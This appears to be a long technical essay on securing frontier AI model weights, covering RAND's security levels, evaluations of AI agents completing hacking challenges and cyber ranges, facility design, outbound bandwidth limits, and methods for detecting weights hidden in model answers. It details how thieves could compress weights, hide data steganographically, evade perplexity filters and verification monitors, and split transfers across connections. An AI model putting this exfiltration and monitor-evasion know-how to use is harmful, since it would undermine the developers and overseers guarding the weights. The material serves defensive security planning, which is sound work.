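RAND defined attackers largely by people and money, and AI is changing how much a given number of people can do with a given budget. The evidence on this changed quickly within a year. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people were given hacking challenges, and half of them could use leading AI models of 2025. The models mostly made no statistically significant difference to who completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

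RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs themselves instead of just advising a person. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. By comparison, an OC1 attacker, the weakest on RAND's scale, has up to $1,000 and several days.

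These challenges had no defender to notice the intruder and respond. AISI has also built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that represented a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no deliberate way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

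AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer should not expect the same results. A state running its own model, or a stolen one, would have no safeguards to get past. At least one real attack has been heavily automated. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used AI agents for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

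This affects RAND's definitions less than its scores, because each grade is defined by comparison with a team of a certain size and skill. If a lone criminal's AI agents can do the work of ten experienced hackers, the criminal is in effect running an OC3 operation, and SL3 is still the level meant to stop it. Such agents would let more people reach each grade, however. A developer that once expected little worse than OC2 attackers may now need SL3, and one that planned for criminals may need part of SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions of all five grades in July 2026 without changing the headcounts or budgets.

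The scores, by contrast, describe feasibility in 2024. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks as liable to change very rapidly. It did not mark the discovery of new software flaws, but the OC1 score of 1 for that method now looks doubtful because models can find ways into a network that nobody put there deliberately.

AI probably has less effect on methods that require people to be physically present. An AI agent can help to plan an armed break-in or write a convincing job application, but a person still has to carry out the break-in or turn up for work. So the gap between OC3 and OC4 may be narrowing faster in hacking than in physical and human operations.

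Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests measuring only how AI helps attackers leave out how it helps defenders. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts that automated attacks will be highly opportunistic and exploit weaknesses left by years of neglected security work. That is reassuring for a well-run facility facing ordinary criminals, but less so for one that a state has singled out, because the state can keep using the same tools against it indefinitely.

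Nobody has a reliable way to turn these test results into new scores. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI's hacking abilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, and no framework for evaluating them is widely accepted. A developer designing a facility now would be wise to treat the 2024 scores for the weaker attackers as underestimates, especially for methods that need only a computer.

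## What a Security Level 4 facility requires

A developer aiming for SL4 has to implement the measures RAND lists for SL1, SL2 and SL3 as well as those for SL4. RAND did not design SL4 to stop a leading state's top-priority operation.

A well-run technology company would recognise most of what the first three levels require as good security. At SL1 the developer encrypts the weights, logs who uses them and usually installs software updates within two weeks. SL2 confines the weights to servers, so no laptop may hold a copy. Staff with sensitive access log in with a physical security key, and an outside firm tries to break in before the developer can call the system secure. SL3 allows only a few central copies of the weights, on machines that do nothing else. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, all employees have background checks, and production systems get critical updates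 within seven days.

The table compares the three upper levels.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Physically separate machines with a few controlled connections | An isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
| Data going out | Limits on some kinds of access | A hardware limit on all connections, such as 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
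| Use of the weights | Through software that makes copying hard | Through simple, specialised hardware at the boundary | Remote connections to the isolated network only where production depends on them |
| Entry | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints | Guards and electronic systems, with extra approval even for a pair | Several armed guards, and nobody works alone |
| Portable devices | Monthly searches for unauthorised devices | No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the machines | Weekly inspection of the machines themselves |
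| Software | An inventory of everything installed | Approved applications only | Built in-house or from an exceptionally reliable source |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger | About 100 people | A dedicated team searching for unknown flaws as well |
| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

### Storing the weights

SL4 begins with a boundary around the weights. RAND calls everything inside it the protected setup, which can be a single server or a whole data centre. The developer's offices are outside, so a hacker who takes over an employee's office computer still has to cross the boundary. A developer can have several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights.

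RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet the storage rules for Security Level 4 (SL4), although a more customised one might. The developer's machines need at least a dedicated room, where they cannot be seen through a window and are kept away from thin walls shared with outsiders. These precautions protect against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that exploit stray signals from the machines. Protection equivalent to that of a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is required only at SL5.

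SL4 requires a hardware speed limit on every network connection out of the protected setup, such as a cable with a low maximum data rate. SL3 limits output for only some kinds of access. The SL4 limit must be in hardware because a thief who controls every computer inside the boundary could switch off a software limit. RAND suggested that all the connections together should carry no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year, but wanted more research on the figure.

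Staff also remove cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennas from the machines, since these could send data out another way. They remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy so that an intruder who reaches a server has nowhere to plug in a drive. They remove speakers because researchers have shown that malicious software can send data out of an isolated computer as sound. Inside the machines, confidential computing should protect the weights while the chips are using them.

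At SL5, the developer chooses between two stricter arrangements. The first is a completely isolated network, where several people must approve anything that leaves. Approved data travels on encrypted media that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The second keeps the weights inside sealed devices that can run or fine-tune the model but have no function for outputting the weights. Banks and certificate authorities similarly protect their most valuable keys in devices called hardware security modules. RAND expected developers to use the isolated network for training and the sealed devices for serving customers, but knew of no such device for AI.

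For a two-terabyte model, SL4's 5% limit comes to 100 gigabytes a year, while SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month comes to 600. SL5 is still stricter in practice because people review each transfer and the network has no continuous connection for a thief to use.

### Guards, doors and devices

SL3 already requires two barriers between any public space and the machines, and guards check for intruders about once an hour. SL4 requires both human guards and electronic systems on every route, day and night. Together, they must prevent anyone, alone or in a pair, from reaching the machines without further approval, because a spy could recruit both people under a two-person rule.

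The facility records everyone who enters in both a paper logbook and an electronic system, so if an intruder hacks the electronic system, the two records will not match.

Nobody may bring a digital device into the protected setup or near it. The ban covers even harmless-looking equipment because it can be used in an attack. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a computer. RAND allows some flexibility further from the weights, where a developer might, for example, forbid visitors' phones throughout the premises but make exceptions for employees.

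SL5 adds armed guards and requires a trusted person to accompany everyone who works on the system. Inspectors also check each device in the isolated network for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs roughly once a week. This takes a lot of labour in a large cluster. If each server took ten minutes, inspecting 1,000 servers would take about 167 hours a week, which is more than four full-time inspectors could do.

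### Using the weights without copying them

Researchers and customers need to use the weights, and anyone who can simply open the file can copy it. SL3 therefore bars even authorised users from doing so. RAND offers three alternatives:

- Users can call functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers might send text and receive text, while trusted researchers might also send corrections back through the model to fine-tune it.
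- Users can run any code they like next to the weights, with a tight limit on the output.
- Users can work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Reviewing the functions takes some skill, because a thief can obtain all the weights by repeatedly calling a harmless-looking function that returns one at a time. RAND also pointed out that popular debugging and interpretability software fits none of the three alternatives, since it gives the user the full weights.

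At SL4, everything that crosses the boundary must pass through specialised hardware. RAND suggested field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits the owner configures, or chips with circuits fixed at manufacture. An attacker who found a flaw in an ordinary server could make it run any program, including one that sends out weights. These chips can be built to handle only a few kinds of message, such as a request for an answer or for fine-tuning, which makes them much harder to take over remotely. But they cannot detect stolen data hidden in a permitted answer, so the facility still needs the outbound limit.

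An attacker might also try to reconstruct a model from its answers. SL4 counters this with a separate program that looks for suspicious outputs, and with small random changes to the answers or to the probabilities behind them. SL5 also makes the computing time independent of the model's weights, so that an attacker can't learn about them by timing the responses. RAND considered such defences less reliable than most of the others on its lists.

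### Who has access

RAND's main limits on access begin at SL3 and carry over to SL4. At most 100 people may run their own code next to the weights, with limits on its output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. Permissions expire unless someone renews them.

These limits would be a big change for some companies. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that around 1,000 employees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. If that figure was roughly right for a single company, RAND's limits would remove this access from more than 80% of those employees. Most could still use the model through the reviewed functions.

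SL4 tightens the checks on the remaining users. Passwords and keys must have at least 128 bits of randomness, so that no ordinary computer could guess them. The developer must also reach the top stage of the "zero trust" model published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Under zero trust, systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the company network. This makes it much harder for an attacker with one stolen login to move from machine to machine.

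At SL5 there is no way to recover a lost key. Recovery systems help honest employees who forget a password, but an impostor could also persuade the people who run them to grant access. The developer has to accept that losing a key could mean losing the data it protects.

### Hardware and software

SL4 requires someone to audit the source code (mainly firmware) of all hardware used in the devices and confirm that it is secure. In 2024 RAND described network cards and accelerators as a particularly large gap. A developer that buys its accelerators cannot close this gap alone, because the manufacturer controls most of the code. Google is better placed than most because it designs its own accelerators.

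Computers with sensitive access need a stripped-down operating system. RAND's examples include Chromebooks and Bottlerocket, a small system for running packaged applications on servers. These systems have fewer programs for an attacker to exploit, and they are easier to monitor because less happens on them.

Only approved applications may run, and each normally needs a thorough security review first. RAND thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail such a review because they depend on so many other pieces of software. In December 2022, for example, an attacker got a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, one of the most widely used platforms, by exploiting the way it fetched a component. RAND expected that securing such a platform, or replacing it with one built in-house, would take a very significant effort.

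All the developer's software must also meet Level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scheme for proving how a program was built. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its network management software, and customers installed it as a normal update. A reliable record of the build makes such tampering harder, but it does not rule out malicious code in the original source. A program can also meet SLSA while relying on components that don't, so the developer has to trace those components separately.

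At SL5, software must come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency, and similar restrictions apply to hardware. RAND also wanted formal verification, a mathematical proof of correct behaviour, for the hardware most important to protecting the weights.

### Monitoring

Some thieves will get in, so staff have to be able to detect them. At SL3, software looks for unusual traffic and people check samples of it. RAND's SL4 rule has staff define a small set of normal communications and investigate everything else, rather than follow the usual approach of looking for signs of an attack. This can catch methods of attack that nobody has described yet. It works best on a system with few functions, which is another reason to keep the boundary simple. RAND doubted that a developer could monitor its whole company this strictly.

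Intruders often try to delete evidence of what they did, so the logs pass through a data diode to a separate network with no other connection. An attacker who controls the main machines can withhold accurate records or send false ones, but cannot change those already stored.

SL4 also requires a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that gives access to the weights. Without this delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both employees were asleep.

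The developer should hide some of its monitoring systems from most employees and invest in good honeypots, traps such as a fake copy of the weights. Any access to the fake triggers an alert, because nobody has an honest reason to open it. RAND included honeypots from SL3 onwards, although it reported that many experts thought them ineffective. RAND added no new monitoring measures at SL5.

### Staff, investors and the security team

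SL4 has two tiers of protection against insiders. Anyone with access to the company's internal systems falls under a programme comparable to those US agencies run for classified data. People with direct access to the weights face stricter checks, modelled on the programme for US personnel who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also suggested occasional integrity tests, which may deter misconduct even if they are not very good at predicting it.

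No outside company may have access to the weights or the protected setup. The developer also has to vet its investors, because a foreign state could use a friendly-looking shareholder to press for weaker security or for a partnership that brings its software inside. Employees need to know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior manager seems to be involved in a theft.

The security team needs about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking. Some must be able to find important new software flaws themselves. Companies with more than 2,000 employees already need a team of more than 100 under SL3, which requires 5% of the workforce to work on security. Hiring people with the right experience will probably be harder than reaching the headcount.

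RAND wanted this team to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, including a veto over products and working arrangements. A commercial company could find this harder to accept than the cost of guards and equipment, especially if a competitor has just released a better model. At SL5, executives and people who handle sensitive material also get physical protection and help from counterintelligence agencies, which makes it harder to threaten or blackmail them.

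### Testing by outsiders

The outside testers at SL3 have generous funding, employee logins and access to the system's design. At SL4 they also need experience dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and they test the doors and guards as well as the computers.

Some tests assume that the attacker is already inside. The security team places harmless software inside the protected setup, where it tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the boundary has a hole. Testers also start from the servers that hold the weights and look for inventive ways to get data out. RAND also expected controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, but did not require the formal certificate.

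The testers have to attack each of the four independent security layers separately. A layer counts as independent only if the developer believes it would keep the weights safe after all the others had failed, and the failure of any one layer counts as a failure of the whole system. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who could defeat any given layer half the time would get through two layers in one attempt out of four, and through all four in one out of 16. These odds hold only if the failures are unrelated, and four layers that all rely on the same manufacturer's firmware may fail together.

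SL5 requires SCIF-level protection, but the government does not have to accredit the site. RAND's experts agreed more on which measures belonged on each list than on which ones contributed most to security, so a developer with a limited budget can't tell from the benchmark which measures to give up first. The most controversial were the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly disrupt productivity and company culture.

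### What needed new engineering

A developer could already buy many of the parts for SL4 in 2024, including data diodes, FPGAs and slow network links, and all of these are available in 2026. The rules on guards, phones, approvals and waiting periods needed money and determination but no new technology. Four of the measures needed substantial engineering:

- **Confidential computing on accelerators.** RAND judged in mid-2024 that this was not ready for production. Nvidia now sells accelerators that have it, but RAND also required protection against physical attacks, which is still a weak point.
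- **Boundary hardware.** The chips existed, but someone had to design a simple and secure device that could pass requests to a large model. The chips are still easy to buy in 2026, and the design work remains.
- **Audited firmware.** Progress depends on the makers of accelerators and network cards, so a developer can't simply buy its way to full compliance.
- **A trustworthy machine-learning platform.** A developer can start on this without waiting for its suppliers. AI coding tools may have made it cheaper than RAND expected in 2024, but people still have to decide whether to trust the result.

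Work on Security Level 5 (SL5) may help with the boundary hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for running trained models, with strict partitions, data diodes and formally verified rules for communication between the partitions. The design isn't a finished product, but an SL4 developer could borrow parts of it.

### How long it would take

RAND (2024) estimated that a developer could complete most of the urgent steps in about a year if it prioritised them. These steps correspond mostly to SL3 and include centralising the copies of the weights, reducing the number of people with access and hiring advanced outside testers. RAND thought that measures against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and put in place, so a developer that started in 2024 might finish around 2029.

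RAND gave no separate estimate for SL4. It presumably lies between the other two estimates and depends on how strictly one reads the list. A developer with a suitable building could probably introduce the guards, boundary and approval rules well before its suppliers had audited all their firmware.

Others have suggested shorter times for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a US government programme in 2025 that would make SL5 possible within two to three years, even if developers did not adopt every measure immediately. Dean forecast a move from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, in a scenario where AI has become superhuman at cybersecurity and the government treats the move as a top priority. The forecast used its own definition of each level, a 95% chance of preventing a theft within two months. In informal polls at AI security workshops, respondents tended to think that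 SL5 would take more than six months even with top-priority government help.

Twelve months seems optimistic for any plan that includes a new building, since accrediting a SCIF alone usually takes at least that long. The timeline also depends on the security level a developer starts from. Thiergart guessed in a talk that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. Companies do not publish enough to check this.

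### An example with 1,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer wants to protect a single two-terabyte model on a cluster of about 1,000 accelerators. In this example, the requirements attributed to RAND come from its benchmark, but the floor plan, staffing and timetable are illustrative. A different design could meet the same requirements.

Fourteen racks of Nvidia's 72-accelerator design hold 1,008 accelerators and draw about 1.7 megawatts, so they fit in one modest hall. Each rack has roughly 13 terabytes of accelerator memory, more than enough for a complete copy of the model. A thief therefore needs access to only one rack, so the whole hall has to be inside the protected area.

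Four smaller rooms, all windowless, adjoin the hall. One contains the boundary hardware, another stores the logs, a third has terminals for researchers, and the last is a workshop for broken parts. RAND requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in from a public area. The chillers and transformers stand outside the boundary, so the contractors who service them never need to enter.

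**The network boundary.** Requests come in on one line and answers go out on another, both through special-purpose chips. RAND's suggested 5% limit allows 100 gigabytes of output a year, or about three kilobytes a second, before any reduction to allow for a thief compressing the weights. This is roughly 500 English words a second, which would be plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular public service. Such a service would need a higher limit or a different design.

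New software enters through a data diode that only lets data in. RAND does not specify this route, but the facility needs some way to receive updates. A second diode carries logs from the hall to the log room. Both rooms are inside the boundary, so the logs do not count towards the outbound allowance. There is no line for remote administration, so administrators have to come to the building.

The developer authorises 20 technicians to work in the hall. They enter in pairs, leave their phones, watches and laptops in lockers, and both scan their badges and sign a paper logbook. A guard checks their names against the day's work orders. RAND's rule is that no pair can get in without further approval, so someone in a separate control room must also release the inner door.

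RAND excludes third parties, so the accelerator manufacturer's engineers cannot enter and have to train the developer's technicians instead. This will slow some repairs, particularly when a new accelerator model has faults that only its designers understand.

Under RAND's rules, a second person must approve a code change, security staff must review it, and at least 24 hours must pass before it reaches the machines. If an engineer submits a change to the program that passes requests to the model at ten on Monday morning, the change can go ahead at ten on Tuesday at the earliest.

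A build server then turns the source code into a working program and records how it did so. The security team signs the program and sends it through the inward diode. Each host checks the signature and rejects anything not on the approved list. The new version runs on one rack for a day before the other 13 receive it.

Staff keep a read-only reference copy of all security-related software, which RAND calls a "gold image", and frequently compare the software on the machines with it. They have to investigate any mismatch, even though it may only be a mistake. The firmware audit is still necessary because an attacker who controls the firmware might hide a mismatch.

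**Removing a failed chip**

At the rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, a cluster of this size would have a confirmed or suspected hardware fault every two or three days. A restart fixes some faults, but others need a new part. RAND's list has no specific procedure for broken accelerators, so the steps here are illustrative.

Accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but not always at once. RAND cites a 2008 experiment in which researchers recovered encryption keys from ordinary computer memory after cutting the power. Two technicians therefore remove a failed board and leave it unpowered in a locked cabinet for a day. Other chips on the board can hold data permanently, so the board then goes to the workshop, where one technician shreds it while the other checks its serial number against the log, and only the fragments leave the building.

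The developer cannot send a failed board back for repair, and an accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The developer would need a contract that lets it destroy failed parts and still get replacements. The manufacturer also cannot examine the destroyed parts, which may make recurring faults harder to diagnose.

A researcher can test the model's answers to 10,000 questions without leaving the office. The questions go in through the request line, and the answers come back at the permitted speed. If each answer is 500 words long, the whole set takes a little over two and a half hours. Fine-tuning can work in much the same way. The researcher sends in examples and instructions, and the changed weights stay inside the facility.

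Interpretability research is harder to arrange because it often requires looking at the weights or the model's intermediate calculations. SL3 would let a researcher upload code remotely and receive a limited amount of output. At SL4, the boundary hardware accepts only simple requests for inference, training or fine-tuning, so the researcher has to come to the terminal room.

Inside the facility, a researcher writes and runs code on a computer with no outside connection, using a separate copy of the model on one rack. The other racks run only audited code, as RAND's conditions for confidential computing require. This keeps a mistake in the experiment from affecting the rest of the cluster. At the end of the day, a reviewer checks a few printed pages of charts before the researcher takes them out.

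A few printed pages can't hold a useful share of two terabytes of weights, so this protects the weights well. It protects research ideas much less, because a person can pick up some of them just by seeing someone else's screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

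## Limits on how fast data can leave a cluster

Most SL4 defences would work for any valuable file, but the limit on outbound data depends on model weights being very large. A thief who controls every computer inside the boundary must still send terabytes through an outbound connection whose speed the developer sets.

### The arithmetic

The shortest time in which a thief can copy a file over a network is:

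time to copy = file size in bits ÷ permitted outbound rate in bits per second

A model with 2 trillion parameters (or weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes.

| Permitted outbound rate | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years |
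| 25 kilobits a second (RAND's 5% a year) | 20 years |

These times are for a thief who uses the whole connection day and night. They don't depend on how the thief got in, so a limit also works against attack methods the developer has never heard of.

### From an essay to a draft standard

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a detailed early version of the idea. It also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum in February 2024 as *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*. Greenblatt worked out whether a developer could cap its uploads and still serve customers, but did not claim to have invented the idea.

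Under the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding about the most efficient use of computing power, developers train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If a developer expected its best model to produce vastly more tokens for users than it read in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected the data leaving the servers over a top model's lifetime to exceed the model's size by no more than a few factors of ten, and hoped compression would close much of that gap. This reasoning does not cover cheaper models, which developers build to answer enormous numbers of requests.

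Redwood Research's essay estimated about a 25% chance that such a limit could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that it would be useful without giving a strong guarantee. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, suggested cables that can physically carry data only slowly, with several independent meters on each. Later, in May 2024, RAND suggested a limit of 5% a year.

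Anthropic introduced a version of these limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing traffic) and calls them more experimental than the company's other new measures. To set them up, Anthropic had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intruders. Anthropic's announcement said that the company expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, but it gave no rate. The protections were not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, so Anthropic was not claiming that the 2025 controls met SL4.

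The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (March 2026) requires the limit to be enforced in hardware at the edge of the weight enclave, the innermost network. It gives no number either, so each developer sets its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where this isn't true.

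### What weakens a limit

A thief can shrink the file before sending it. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the result to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept more damage and repair it later with extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports compression of 16 to 100 times relative to 16-bit weights. This is equivalent to 8 to 50 times for the 8-bit example, which would cut the 185 days to about 4 to 23 days.

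The lower figure has better support. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressed about 16-fold and then repaired with further training, scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at a slightly milder compression, although it had only a twentieth as much repair training. The most extreme ratios come from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, without testing whether the model still worked. Brown and colleagues tested no model near the size of a frontier model. A cautious developer might still plan for a thief who needs only one bit per weight. For the theft to still take 185 days, the developer would have to lower the limit from 1 megabit to 125 kilobits a second.

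The rate in the formula is the total across all exits. If ten connections each allow 1 megabit a second, a thief who controls all ten needs less than three weeks. The network for remote administration counts too, and so does any second facility that holds the same model, since a thief could take half the file from each. Developers could make the pieces harder to fit together by regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. When Brown and colleagues attacked this defence, they could undo the rearrangement for a single layer of a small model with little computation, but rebuilding a whole model looked much harder.

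Some attackers can wait out a slow connection. If a developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days has a (1 − *p*)^*T* chance of succeeding. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 83% of the time. At 1% a day, this falls to about 16%. A slow connection therefore protects much better when somebody is also watching it. A thief who already has an earlier version needs only the update. At 1 megabit a second, a four-gigabyte update, about the size of Cursor's, would take about nine hours.

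A network limit does not stop people from carrying data out on removable media. Someone who takes ten minutes to carry a full two-terabyte drive out of the building moves data at about 27 gigabits a second, faster than any connection in the table. In Greenblatt's design, the data centre therefore has a single entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another.

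### What a limit costs

A token takes about 16 bits to send without compression, since the model's vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens. A limit of 1 megabit a second therefore allows about 5.4 billion tokens a day.

This is a lot for people to read. Shared among 1,000 researchers, it comes to 5.4 million tokens each per day, or about 4 million words. Developers rarely publish how much their own staff use. AI agents, however, produce text around the clock, and at an illustrative 50 tokens a second each, 1,250 of them would fill the connection. A developer with more agents than that would have to let them work inside the boundary and send out only their results. Thiergart and colleagues recommend doing this and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave.

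A large public service needs far more bandwidth. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its service for software developers was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. That is 1,600 times what the 1-megabit connection can carry. Much of this traffic was presumably customers' input, which doesn't have to leave the cluster. If only a tenth was output, the service would still need 160 megabits a second across all of OpenAI's models and sites, and at that rate the two-terabyte file could leave in 28 hours.

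Other figures are of a similar order. Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 280 megabits a second in total. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites RAND's figure that traffic in and out of data centres often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day, or tens of megabits a second. Images make the problem worse because, by Brown and colleagues' estimates, one image takes as much data as 50 days of a user's text.

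Compression can also help the defender. In the Redwood Research design, the protected data centre sends its answers to an outer one, and both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. The weaker model predicts each next token, so the inner data centre only has to send a few bits to correct it, and almost none when the prediction is good. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token might be possible, but was very unsure.

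Later measurements are less favourable. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size with an ordinary small model, and to 9% with versions adapted to the topic. At 9%, or about 1.5 bits per token, the 160 megabits a second would fall to about 14, and the file could leave in 13 days. In tests on competition mathematics, asking the model to restate its answer briefly before compression reduced the size to 3 or 4%, although users would then get the restatement instead of the original answer.

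The same paper tests a far more drastic method, though for now it is a poor substitute for access to the large model. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem, then asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to come out. On problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had got right, it then found the correct answer 23 to 72% of the time on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Most of this improvement came from the small model checking its own work. It often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and on one set of competition problems it did better. The large model also had the correct answer while replying, which it would not have in ordinary use.

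A developer could therefore give the newest model a slow connection and sell access to an older one from a less protected site. To sell access to the newest model widely, it has to allow a connection fast enough that someone could steal the model in days or weeks, and then find some way to inspect the outgoing data.

### Detecting weights hidden in answers

Inspection is difficult because a thief can hide data in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. For example, choosing "big" or "large" at an agreed place in a sentence can convey one bit. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who controls the servers and up to 0.2% of the customer accounts that receive the answers. They assumed up to a tenth of each answer could carry hidden data. They estimated that the thief would need about six months to extract a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, compressed 32-fold, through text alone.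 If every user also received one image a day, it would take less than four days.

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Adam Karvonen, 2024) proposes a simple filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter catches crude attempts to send out weights, such as long strings of numbers, but a careful thief can evade it by hiding the weights in plausible sentences.

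The method in the 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues relies on how models generate text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number determines which one it writes. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the process and should get almost exactly the same answer.

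The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks some answers at random and calculates which tokens an untampered run could have produced. It checks a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating it. The calculation never matches the logged answers perfectly because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. In the experiments, rounding could have changed which token was chosen for about 2% of tokens. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only within this variation from rounding.

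The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could extract less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked answers could carry, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. In their example, with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. This is a worst case for the defender, and a real thief would probably extract less. But the thief could also compress the weights, and eightfold compression would cut 200 days to 25.

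The paper gives the false alarm rate as 0.01 in one place and 0.01% in another. At 5.4 billion tokens a day, that would mean either 54 million or 540,000 false alarms daily. Either way, a security team would have to look for patterns across many answers instead of investigating each alarm. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, reports that a version of the test reliably detects misconfigured models from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but this version does not identify which answer in a batch is at fault.

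The method also needs a verification server and logs that the attacker has not compromised, and it does not cover information leaked through signals such as message timing. If an attacker has taken over the main servers, the developer has to explain why they could not also take over the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware, possibly with almost no network connection.

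### Short secrets

None of these measures protects small secrets, because any limit slow enough to do so would also stop a research team from working. At 100 kilobits a second, a thief could send out a 32-byte encryption key in under three milliseconds and a megabyte of training code in 80 seconds. If verification slowed the thief by a factor of 200, the key would still take only about half a second and the code about four and a half hours.

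Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the main principle for protecting research ideas, which can leak without any network. Compartmentalisation means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. Keys need storage that even the facility's own programs cannot read.

### Training at several sites

Developers sometimes spread one training run over several data centres because no single site has enough power or chips. The sites must keep their copies of the model synchronised by exchanging gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. Each weight has one correction, so an uncompressed exchange is about as large as the model. Over a 1-megabit connection, one exchange for the two-terabyte model would take 185 days. That rate would also rule out Cursor's updates after every training step.

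The draft SL5 standard confines each weight enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that reinforcement learning might work if couriers carried the gradients between sites once a day. Two terabytes a day averages 185 megabits a second, so the delay would be a bigger problem than the volume. Each site would have to work for a day without the other sites' gradients, which training runs normally combine at every step.

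They also list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If one can, they might relax the rule. Otherwise, a developer that wants SL5 may need one site large enough for the whole training run, and it would have to decide this before choosing land and a power supply.

Couriers would also be hard to reconcile with RAND's SL5 benchmark, which allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by any route. If that cap covers transfers between a developer's own sites, one full exchange of gradients would use more than three years' allowance.

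## Protecting weights inside the chip, and the physical attacks of 2025

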